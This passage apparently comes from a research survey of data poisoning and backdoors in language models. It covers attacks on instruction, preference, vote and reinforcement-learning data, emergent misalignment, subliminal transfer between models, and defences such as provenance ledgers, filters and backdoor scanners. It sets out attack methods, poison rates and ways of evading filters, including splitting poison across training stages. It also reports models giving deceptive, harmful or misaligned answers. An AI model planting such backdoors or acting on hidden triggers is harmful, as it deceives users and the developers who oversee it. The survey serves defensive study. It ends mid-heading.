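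*I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026) describes a case closer to poisoning, but nobody has confirmed it. The anonymous writer says they uploaded 1,000 examples of clean code along with 50 that contained a backdoor. The dataset supposedly stayed online for six months and was downloaded 2,400 times, until the writer reported it and Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours. The accompanying picture is an AI-generated mock-up of the original page. Fifty examples could plausibly plant a backdoor, since a similar number was enough for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the writer doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the dataset.

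Researchers have carried out at least one demonstration on the live Hugging Face site, using a model rather than a dataset. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited an open language model to give false information on one subject and perform normally on others, then uploaded it under a name that imitated its real developer, EleutherAI. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the model had more than 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it. Its page said that the model was for research and was not from the real EleutherAI, but did not mention the false information. The case shows how easily people trust a familiar name, but it did not involve training data, because Huynh and Hardouin changed the weights directly.

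### How tampering shows

A changed hash proves that a file has changed, but the change is usually innocent. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, for example. Carlini and colleagues compared the original pictures from CC-3M with what the same links returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A developer who rejected every mismatch would be left with about a third of the dataset. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small changes, would let the developer keep more of it, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash.

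A changed picture is more suspicious if the domain has also changed owners since the maintainers compiled the list. Carlini and colleagues searched for this combination among the CC-3M domains that hosted more than ten pictures. They found one such domain, owned by a reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, where about 183 million pictures had changed at least slightly within nine months, they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing that looked malicious. The search would miss an attacker who broke into a site without buying its domain.

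An inspector can spot repeated motifs more easily by looking at many pictures together. If a quarter of a dataset contains the same logo, a random sheet of 12 pictures will include it at least twice about 84% of the time. At a poison rate of 5%, the figure drops to about 12%. Sorting the pictures by subject first would help in the backpack case, because the logo would then appear repeatedly on the same sheet. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could often spot the logos when shown several pictures at once, and that after detecting one it found the others more reliably. They did not measure how well this works on a full dataset.

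A dataset's history can also reveal tampering. In a copy of Wikipedia, the sign is an edit made shortly before the copying program reached the article and reversed soon afterwards. Comparing the copy with the article as it stood a day later would reveal many such edits. For shared datasets, the warning sign may be an unfamiliar account offering an improved version of a popular collection. *I'm worried about adversarial training data* points out that volunteers constantly copy and edit fine-tuning sets with little record of who changed what. Someone could add poison to a well-known set and upload it as a "supercleaned" version. A developer can check such a version by comparing it with the original row by row. A cleaned copy should mostly have rows missing or corrected, so any new rows need an explanation.

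## Instruction, preference and feedback data

Post-training uses so little data that an attacker can control a noticeable share of it with few examples. A hundred poisoned prompts would have made up about 0.1% of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning set. Each example also affects the model's behaviour more directly than a web page does, because it shows the model how to answer a request or which of two answers to prefer.

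To reach this data, an attacker usually has to be a contractor who writes or rates answers, the supplier of a dataset, or a user of a chatbot whose developer trains on users' votes.

### Instruction data

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, ran an early test of how few bad examples an attacker needs. They trained models of 770 million to 11 billion weights on ten collections of about 500 examples each, which taught the models to judge whether a text was positive or toxic. They put negative texts that mentioned a chosen name and were labelled "positive" into five of the collections. With 100 of these, roughly 2% of the data, the model with 3 billion weights misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the name, drawn from 13 tasks that were absent from the training data, such as spotting hate speech. Its accuracy on other texts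 did not suffer. A website that used the model as a moderator might therefore let abuse through whenever it included the name.

The attack also worked with correctly labeled examples, so checking the labels would not reveal it. With texts that were positive, though often only slightly, 100 examples led to a 55.6% error rate and 400 led to 77.6%.

In a second attack, the team tried to make the models fail at any task, such as translating or summarising, when the name appeared. The damage depended on how many training tasks contained poisoned examples. With 756 poisoned examples in two tasks, the name lowered scores by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who can add a few examples to many datasets may therefore do more damage than one who controls a single dataset.

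The models learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the clean ones. Stopping training after two of the ten passes through the data cut the first attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%.

A trigger can also be a dialect. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic, stereotyped answers. At a poison rate of 1%, a model with one billion parameters gave markedly more toxic answers to prompts in that dialect, while its answers to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. People who use the dialect trigger the backdoor, and are harmed by it, just by writing as they normally do. A tester who writes only in standard English would miss it.

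### Human ratings

Developers who collect human ratings often use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. For each pair of answers, training tries to reduce the penalty

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the penalty is 0.13. If a dishonest rater swaps the two answers, the penalty rises to 2.13, and training lowers the better answer's score relative to the other's. In the next step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rater never scores these new answers, so they can influence the assistant only through the reward model.

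Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. They altered a public set of ratings from Anthropic and trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the altered set. The table shows how often the reward models scored the safer answer higher.

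| Ratings poisoned | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 conversations, made the reward models slightly less accurate than chance when the trigger was present. Changing the final assistant required poisoning about 5%, or roughly 2,100 conversations. If 200 raters shared the work equally, one dishonest rater could corrupt the reward model, but it would take ten to plant the backdoor in the assistant.

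The weakness of the poisoned reward model cannot fully explain this gap. At 4%, the smaller reward model favoured harmful answers almost as often as at 5%, yet the assistant stayed safe. During reinforcement learning, the assistant has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered request before the reward model can reward it, and more poisoned requests give it more chances to do so. The share of poisoned data also seemed to matter more than the number of times the assistant trained on it. Two passes through data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%.

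The backdoor's trigger made the model give harmful answers even on subjects that the poisoned ratings never covered. This did not happen when the researchers used the same data for instruction tuning alone. A backdoor limited to one harmful subject required poisoning only 3% of the data.

The experiment assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that the developer reused the raters' requests during reinforcement learning. Looking for harmful requests would not expose the attacker, because honest raters also write them to teach the model to refuse. An attacker could not have poisoned Olmo 3's preference data this way, because no human raters chose the answers.

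### Votes from users

Some developers also train on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A user can choose the request and judge the answer but can't write the answer. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that this restriction protects the model less than it seems to, because a user can often prompt the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then upvote that answer.

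The team simulated such votes and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. Given two answers to choose from, the model picked a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%.

People rarely give a chatbot two prepared answers, though. When the team asked open questions about the same subjects, the model still answered according to what it had learned in pretraining, even with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

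Insecure code was easier to plant. With the original 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's answers to open coding requests contained the chosen flaw. The team suggests that votes can more easily strengthen a model's existing behavior than replace what it has learned with a new claim. Such flaws are common in public code, so the model had probably learned them before the voting began.

Ordinary votes did little to weaken the effect of the false ones. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. One person could cast 100 votes in a day. But the 73% figure comes from the two-answer test, and a company could limit how many votes it accepts from each account. The training method may also matter. The researchers report that direct preference optimisation, a widely used alternative, produced an effect of about 11% in the two-answer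 test for the invented animal and 5% on open questions.

### Rewards and training environments

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks mathematical answers or runs code against tests. There is no rater to corrupt, but an attacker can still tamper with the tasks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack using poisoned tasks in which the model could earn the reward only by also giving a harmful answer. About 200 of these examples were enough to implant the backdoor, and performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Without the backdoor's trigger, the model was about as safe as a normal one.

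Reinforcement learning can strengthen poison from an earlier stage, even when its tasks are clean and its rewards are untampered. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) poisoned instruction data with examples in which a model sends the user's question to an outside server and uses the reply. After instruction tuning, the two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, did this in at most 0.2% of their answers.

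Reinforcement learning then rewarded the habit because the server gave correct answers. Suppose a model writes four answers to a hard question, and only the one that used the server is right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The server's answer is 0.75 above average, so training makes the model more likely to use the server. Qwen3-8B never contacted the server during the first 144 training steps, but did so almost every time by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98%. On questions unlike those in training, the rates were about 20% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

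Whoever runs the server can read the questions it receives and influence what the model learns. In one test, the server's replies included a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer. By the end of the test, Qwen3-8B mentioned that brand in 68% of its answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%, even when it had not contacted the server. The same attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which recognised the recommendation as advertising and refused to repeat it.

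The experiment gave the attacker favourable conditions. The server stayed online throughout training, the training environment allowed internet connections, and the server held the answers to every question in training and testing. A developer could stop this particular attack by blocking outside connections. It is unclear how much poison the attack needs, because Lai and colleagues report that a backdoor planted at a poison rate of 2% was too weak for reinforcement learning to amplify, but they list rates below 1% for the experiments in an appendix.

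### Narrow faults and broad misbehaviour

In all these attacks, someone chose the behaviour to plant, but fine-tuning on faulty answers can also cause behaviour that doesn't appear in those answers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

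Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), which reused these datasets, confirms that the educational version differed only in the wording of the requests. The flaws in the code therefore can't explain the misbehaviour on their own. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to act like someone who secretly gives users dangerous code, and continued to act like that person on other subjects.

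Other kinds of bad advice have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice, with 168 prompts on other subjects. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for financial advice and 27.3% for sports advice.

What such percentages mean is less certain. Researchers usually ask another language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and count it as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, applied this test to models trained on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Another team had reported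 4.0% after training on malicious code. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that anyone put harmful material in the data.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets and found that models that misbehaved at similar overall rates could do so in very different ways. Deception increased most consistently. All the models also became less coherent, so some bad answers may reflect damage to general competence.

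A little good data may not undo the effect as quickly as early results suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and even protect the model from further bad advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared, and further training on risky advice could misalign the model again.

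A company might cause emergent misalignment by accident if it fine-tuned a model on a large amount of its own faulty code. The evidence comes from datasets of faulty answers, so it is unclear whether occasional bugs in mostly correct code would have the same effect. A company that fine-tunes on code should still test the model on other subjects, because a coding test would not detect the misalignment.

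### Data written by another model

Developers often train a new model, the student, on text from an existing one, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that the student can pick up the teacher's traits even when the text seems unrelated to them, an effect they call subliminal learning.

In one experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept 10,000 lists that contained only numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Lists the model wrote without the instruction had no such effect.

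Harmful traits also pass from teacher to student. The team made a misaligned GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning it on insecure code, had it write number lists, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of the secure-code and educational-code models. When the misaligned teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, its student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, even though the team had removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned.

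Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer is to be expected when the teacher and student start with the same weights. A simple version of the argument uses one small training step. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how each output responds to each weight. Training the student to imitate the teacher moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's own change, multiply the two:

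Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait and almost always moves towards it, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models had started with different weights, the gap between their outputs would mostly reflect those starting weights rather than Δ.

The experiments fit this explanation. Traits generally passed only between models with the same starting point. They passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share one. Some animal preferences did not transfer in open models, for unknown reasons. This form of subliminal learning would probably not have affected Olmo 3, because other companies' models wrote many of its training answers.

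*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect that does cross between model families. The teacher model had a hidden preference for a person, country or religion and wrote short answers to everyday requests. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Student models from three other families or generations, trained on the remaining answers, still named the subject as their favourite in 6% to 96% of tests, depending on the model and subject, while models trained on clean answers never did. Having another model rewrite every answer didn't reliably stop the transfer.

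This transfer may work differently from the transfer through number lists. Cloud and colleagues argue that a trait carried by the meaning of the text should pass between unrelated models, and this one did. Ordinary answers can carry more faint hints than numbers can, through vocabulary and tone, and a filter that judges answers one by one could miss a hint that becomes clear only over thousands of them.

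### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* found cases in which adding clean examples made a poison much stronger instead of diluting it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned a certain first name. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from the normal model, for requests with other names or none, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the chosen name and never when it didn't.

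The clean lists probably helped by showing the student the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the feature that distinguishes the poisoned lists. Without the clean lists, every training request both asks for numbers and mentions the name, so the student can link the German-speaking teacher to either, and the number task is more prominent. The trait then stays hidden on ordinary questions, because they don't ask for lists of numbers. Longer training does not explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

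The researchers describe this with a simple formula for L, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how readily the student links the trait to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions did bring the German answers back to zero.

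The effect also occurs with poison that an inspector could see. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird's name, each containing the trigger and answered with an obsolete 19th-century name. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions containing the trigger. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised that share to 71.9%.

A third experiment concerns inoculation prompting, a safety method. Developers who must train on examples of cheating add an instruction that openly asks for it, so that the model won't cheat when the instruction is absent. Qwen3-8B trained only on such examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given the instruction, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When cheating examples made up a fifth of the training data and the rest were normal, the rate was 15.7%, because the instruction had become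 an unintended trigger.

These results complicate the rule that the number of poisoned examples determines whether an attack works. The table compares what happened when researchers added clean data.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Effect of more clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning | Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | Very small |
| Hillel and colleagues | False financial news | Small |
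| Draganov and colleagues | Hidden fondness, no trigger | Weakened it |
| *Homeopathic Learning* | German answers after a name | Strengthened it, if the clean data resembled the poison |

In *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. This makes sense for a behaviour without a trigger, because the clean answers teach the model how to behave in the same situations. When there is a trigger, clean data doesn't teach the model how to respond to it, and can even help the model distinguish the trigger from other input.

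The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the German backdoor, even with 100,000 clean ones. Clean data also helps the attack only up to a point. Once a training batch contained less than one poisoned example on average, adding more clean data weakened the effect. All the language models in these experiments were small, and nobody has tested whether the same thing happens in pretraining. But a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

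### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Larger models learn more from each example, which could make them easier to poison. The results after pretraining are mixed.

| Experiment | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, wrong judgements | 770 million to 11 billion weights | Larger models more vulnerable, levelling off at 3 billion |
| Wan and colleagues, failure at any task | 770 million to 11 billion | Largest model lost 25.0 points, smallest 36.9 |
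| Rando and Tramèr | 7 and 13 billion | No clear difference |
| Abbas and colleagues | 1 and 3 billion | Larger model more vulnerable |
| Draganov and colleagues | Gemma 3 models of different sizes | Larger models more vulnerable |
| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* | Eight open models | No clear relationship |

Bowen and colleagues made the widest comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, a model with 72 billion weights learned hidden backdoors from mild poisoning much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

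Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at applying what they learn from one task to another, which helps poison spread to tasks the poisoned data did not cover. That explanation fits their first attack but not their second, in which the largest model was the least affected. The second attack is the only experiment in the table that gives a developer good reason to expect a larger model to be safer.

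### Poison split between stages

An attacker might also split the poison between pretraining and a later stage. Web pages could introduce a fictional gardener who speaks in rhyme whenever a violet wheelbarrow appears. Later, a few fine-tuning examples could give the assistant this gardener's name, home town and favourite flower. Someone inspecting either dataset alone would see only a harmless story or biography, but the assistant might connect the two and start to rhyme when a violet wheelbarrow is mentioned.

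There is good evidence for part of this argument. In the Terminator experiment, harmless fine-tuning examples were enough to make the model act like a villain it had learned about in pretraining. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors* became much stronger during clean instruction tuning, and those in Lai and colleagues' experiment were almost invisible until reinforcement learning. In each case, a behavioural test before the later stage would have understated the danger.

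But none of these experiments measured what an attacker gains by splitting the poison across stages. Nobody planted the Terminator films as poison, and Lai and colleagues put all their poisoned examples in a single stage. Those examples openly showed a model contacting an unknown server, so the backdoor was easier to see in the data than in the model's behaviour.

Splitting the poison also has drawbacks. The planted web pages must get through the crawlers and filters of the same company whose fine-tuning data the attacker can later reach. If an attacker had a 20% chance of getting the pages through and an independent 10% chance of reaching the fine-tuning data, the chance of doing both would be 2%. For a famous person, company or country, planting pages may be unnecessary, because ordinary web pages already supply the background. A split therefore seems most useful for an obscure subject,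 which would otherwise need long and conspicuous explanations in the fine-tuning data.

Researchers could test this directly by training two base models that differ only in whether their data includes the background story. They could then compare how many fine-tuning examples each model needs to learn the behaviour, and how often inspectors notice those examples. Developers can test the data and the model at each stage, including the finished model, without waiting for the result.

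## Checking a pipeline for poison

A developer can easily delete a bad file before training, but may have to retrain the model once it has learned from the file. So it makes sense to apply checks in the order that data moves through the pipeline. Some of the most useful measures record where data came from or limit what a poisoned model can do, rather than detecting poison.

### Records, hashes and signatures

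*AI Data Security* (2025) gives official advice on what to do before collecting data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with partners that include CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the advice to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

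The central recommendation is to keep a ledger that records where each piece of data came from and every later change to it. People can add entries but cannot alter old ones, and whoever changes the data signs the new version cryptographically. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data.

A ledger catches tampering that happens after the data arrives, including tampering by employees. It takes engineering time and storage, because even a permanently resized picture needs its own entry. It can't show that the data was good to begin with, since false data can be signed too. It may be most useful after someone finds poison, when the developer needs a list of everything else from the same source.

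Under the NSA guidance, publishers of downloadable datasets should supply a hash of every item, and users should discard any item that doesn't match its hash. Users who followed this rule would discard most of an old image dataset such as CC-3M. Mismatches should be rare in a fixed archive of text or code, so users would lose little data by rejecting them.

Hashes don't help with a fresh crawl, because nobody has an approved version of each page to compare with. The guidance suggests looking for consensus instead, such as trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This check would stop an attacker who had bought one expired domain. It would be less effective against the Pravda network, which can repeat a claim across hundreds of sites, and it would discard true statements that appear on only one page. The developer would also have to count the copies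 before deduplication removes them.

The guidance's recommendation to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples conflicts with later experiments. Extra clean data may dilute a false claim, but it made little difference to the backdoors Souly and colleagues tested and sometimes strengthened those in *Homeopathic Learning*.

### Comments and page snapshots

Ordinary filters pass or reject whole pages, so a bad comment can get through if it is on the same page as a good article. Graf and colleagues propose three remedies but have not tested any of them.

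The simplest precaution is to treat comments separately from the main text. A developer can remove them by changing one setting in common extractors, but this also discards useful discussion. Scoring comments separately keeps more of that discussion and lets a filter reject a bad comment without losing the article. A false but fluent comment could still pass the filter, and the separation doesn't help on forums, where users' posts are the main text.

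A developer can also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. If the developer samples such pages a quarter as often, an attacker needs four times as many comments to get the same expected number into the corpus. Honest small sites lose influence too, and the attacker can move to sites that require an account.

The developer can also compare snapshots of a page from successive crawls and flag user text added between them. This requires an earlier copy, which many pages won't have. It also flags honest new comments, so deleting all the flagged text would remove a lot of harmless material. Holding the flagged text back until the next crawl would at least give moderators time to remove spam.

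Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and moderating comments. Graf and colleagues note that platforms such as WordPress run a large share of the pages with comments, so changes there could protect many sites at once. None of these measures applies to pages the attacker owns.

### What a filter's error rates mean

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, of which 2,500 are poisoned. A filter catches 99% of poisoned documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones (its false positive rate). It therefore catches 2,475 poisoned documents and misses 25. It also flags about a million clean documents, so only about one in 400 flagged documents is poisoned.

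Throwing away everything the filter flags would remove 0.1% of the corpus, which hardly matters unless the false alarms fall mainly on one small language or subject. But reading the flagged documents first, at a minute each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work per million documents.

The table shows what happens at other levels of recall. The last column assumes that 250 surviving documents are enough, as they were for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

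| Recall | Poisoned documents left from 2,500 | Documents an attacker needs before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 375 | 1,667 |
| 90% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 2 or 3 | 250,000 |

At 85% recall, the attack still works, and the developer has discarded a million clean documents without preventing it. If the attack needs n documents and the filter's recall is r, the attacker must get n / (1 − r) documents to the filter. At 99% recall, that is a hundred times as many documents as the attack needs without a filter. Under the earlier estimate for public comments, the attacker would have to post about 630,000 comments instead of 6,300, which would give moderators far more to notice.

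*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that filters need near-perfect recall. That seems right for gibberish payloads, but the paper's results suggest that a mediocre filter could help much more against a complicated payload. The full-strength attack used about 500,000 documents. A filter with 85% recall would leave 75,000, and in single runs with 50,000, the rare trigger hardly worked in two of the three model sizes.

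Developers rarely know a filter's true recall, because they can measure it only on poison they already have. A filter trained to find fake chat transcripts might catch 99% of them but almost none of the documents that state a backdoor's rule in ordinary prose. Attackers can also test their drafts against a public filter before posting them.

### Scanning code and coding models

Tests and static analysis are practical to run on a whole code collection and catch many ordinary faults, but they are weaker against code written to get past them. A 2024 attack called CodeBreaker disguised insecure code well enough to evade GPT-4 and five common scanners, including CodeQL, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

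Newer language models can detect much of this disguised code. The test used 300 samples of insecure code, half disguised to evade scanners and half to evade GPT-4. Without a hint about what to look for, GPT-4 found the flaw in 36% of the first half and 12% of the second. GPT-5 mini found it in about 95% of both. Because all 300 samples were insecure, the test doesn't show how often either model would flag secure code by mistake.

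The team's own tool, CodeScan, examines the trained model instead of the data. It needs only the ability to send the model prompts, so a customer can use it without access to the weights. For each type of vulnerability, it works as follows:

1. It takes 20 pieces of ordinary code that stop just before a sensitive operation, such as displaying a web page.
2. It adds the same token to the end of each piece and lets the model continue. It repeats this with other tokens until it finds a payload or runs out of tokens.
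3. It replaces names and values in the continuations with placeholders, then groups the continuations by structure, line by line.
4. If one structure dominates, it asks another language model, here GPT-5 mini, whether that code contains the vulnerability.

The method doesn't require the trigger, because a poisoned model that has begun writing its payload will usually finish it. A structure counts as dominant if more than five continuations share it and the next most common structure has no more than half as many. In less clear cases, CodeScan calculates the entropy

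H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of continuations with structure i. Four structures with five continuations each give the maximum for four groups, which is 2. If the groups contain 9, 8, 2 and 1, H is about 1.6. This is below the cut-off of 85% of the maximum, so CodeScan keeps the two largest groups for inspection.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most with about 7 billion weights and the largest with 34 billion. It flagged all 84 of the poisoned 7-billion-weight models and recovered the correct payload from 81 of them. It also flagged 7.4% of the clean models. If a company scanned 1,000 models, 10 of them poisoned, it could expect to find all 10 and wrongly flag about 73 clean ones. An engineer would then have to read the suspicious code that CodeScan recovered from each flagged model.

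Scanning a poisoned model for one type of vulnerability took 58 minutes on average. Clean models can take longer because the program stops early only when it finds something. The team capped each scan at six hours, so checking a clean model for 20 vulnerabilities could take up to five days on one machine.

CodeScan only checks for vulnerabilities the developer has named in advance, so it would miss a planted mistake of any other kind. It also missed one of three payloads when all three shared a trigger, though that payload rarely worked. In tests on one model, using less poison didn't help the attacker, because CodeScan found the payload at amounts too small to make the attack reliable. All the poisoning took place in fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to poison from pretraining.

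### Searching a finished model for a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that checks language models in general for backdoors. Using it requires access to the model's weights, but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

The scanner exploits a side effect of poisoning, which is that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many turn out to be near-copies of poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner then picks out strings that recur and places each one in front of ordinary prompts to look for three signs:

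- The output becomes much more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the string.
- The prompt draws little on the string inside the model.

The last sign uses attention, the set of numbers that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. For a candidate string of X tokens followed by a prompt of Y tokens, the scanner calculates

A = Σ aᵢⱼ / (X × Y),

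where aᵢⱼ is the attention from prompt token i to string token j, averaged over several layers of the model. A low value suggests that the model handles the string separately from the request. This makes sense for a backdoor that gives the same reply whatever the user asks.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-reply backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several. The method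 also assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning. A model might be less likely to recite a few hundred poisoned documents from a huge pretraining corpus.

A search can sometimes find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Further training on clean data can remove such responses to inexact triggers, so a developer should search both before and after that training.

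Other methods give an investigator less information. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found prompts similar to the triggers of two publicly available backdoored models, but none of the prompts activated the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew the payload and searched for triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its trigger.

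Further training can remove a backdoor that nobody has found, but the results vary too much between experiments to rely on. *Sleeper Agents* found that adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, made backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which doesn't require the trigger.

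### Evidence from a full-sized model

The best public evidence on searching a very large model for backdoors comes from a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that contestants received the full weights of three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and online access to the models' answers and internal activity. The organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to plant the backdoors.

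In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard relays the official results. About 15 people found the backdoor in a smaller warm-up model, three found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by another contestant, reports that prompting and studying the models' activity failed, but other methods using the models' internals partly succeeded.

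Contestants may have had less time and computing power than a large company would, but they knew that every model contained a backdoor. An auditor who finds nothing has to consider how likely the search was to catch a backdoor. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% chance that a model has one. If the search would find one in three backdoors, as with the large models in the contest, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 7%. If it would find 88%, as Microsoft's scanner did for fixed replies in smaller models, the chance falls to about 1.3%.

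The evidence for the other checks is weaker at this scale. Microsoft tested its scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights, and the measures that Graf and colleagues propose have no test results at any size. Hashes and signatures work the same way for models of any size, but they verify only that data hasn't changed.

### Limiting what an agent can do

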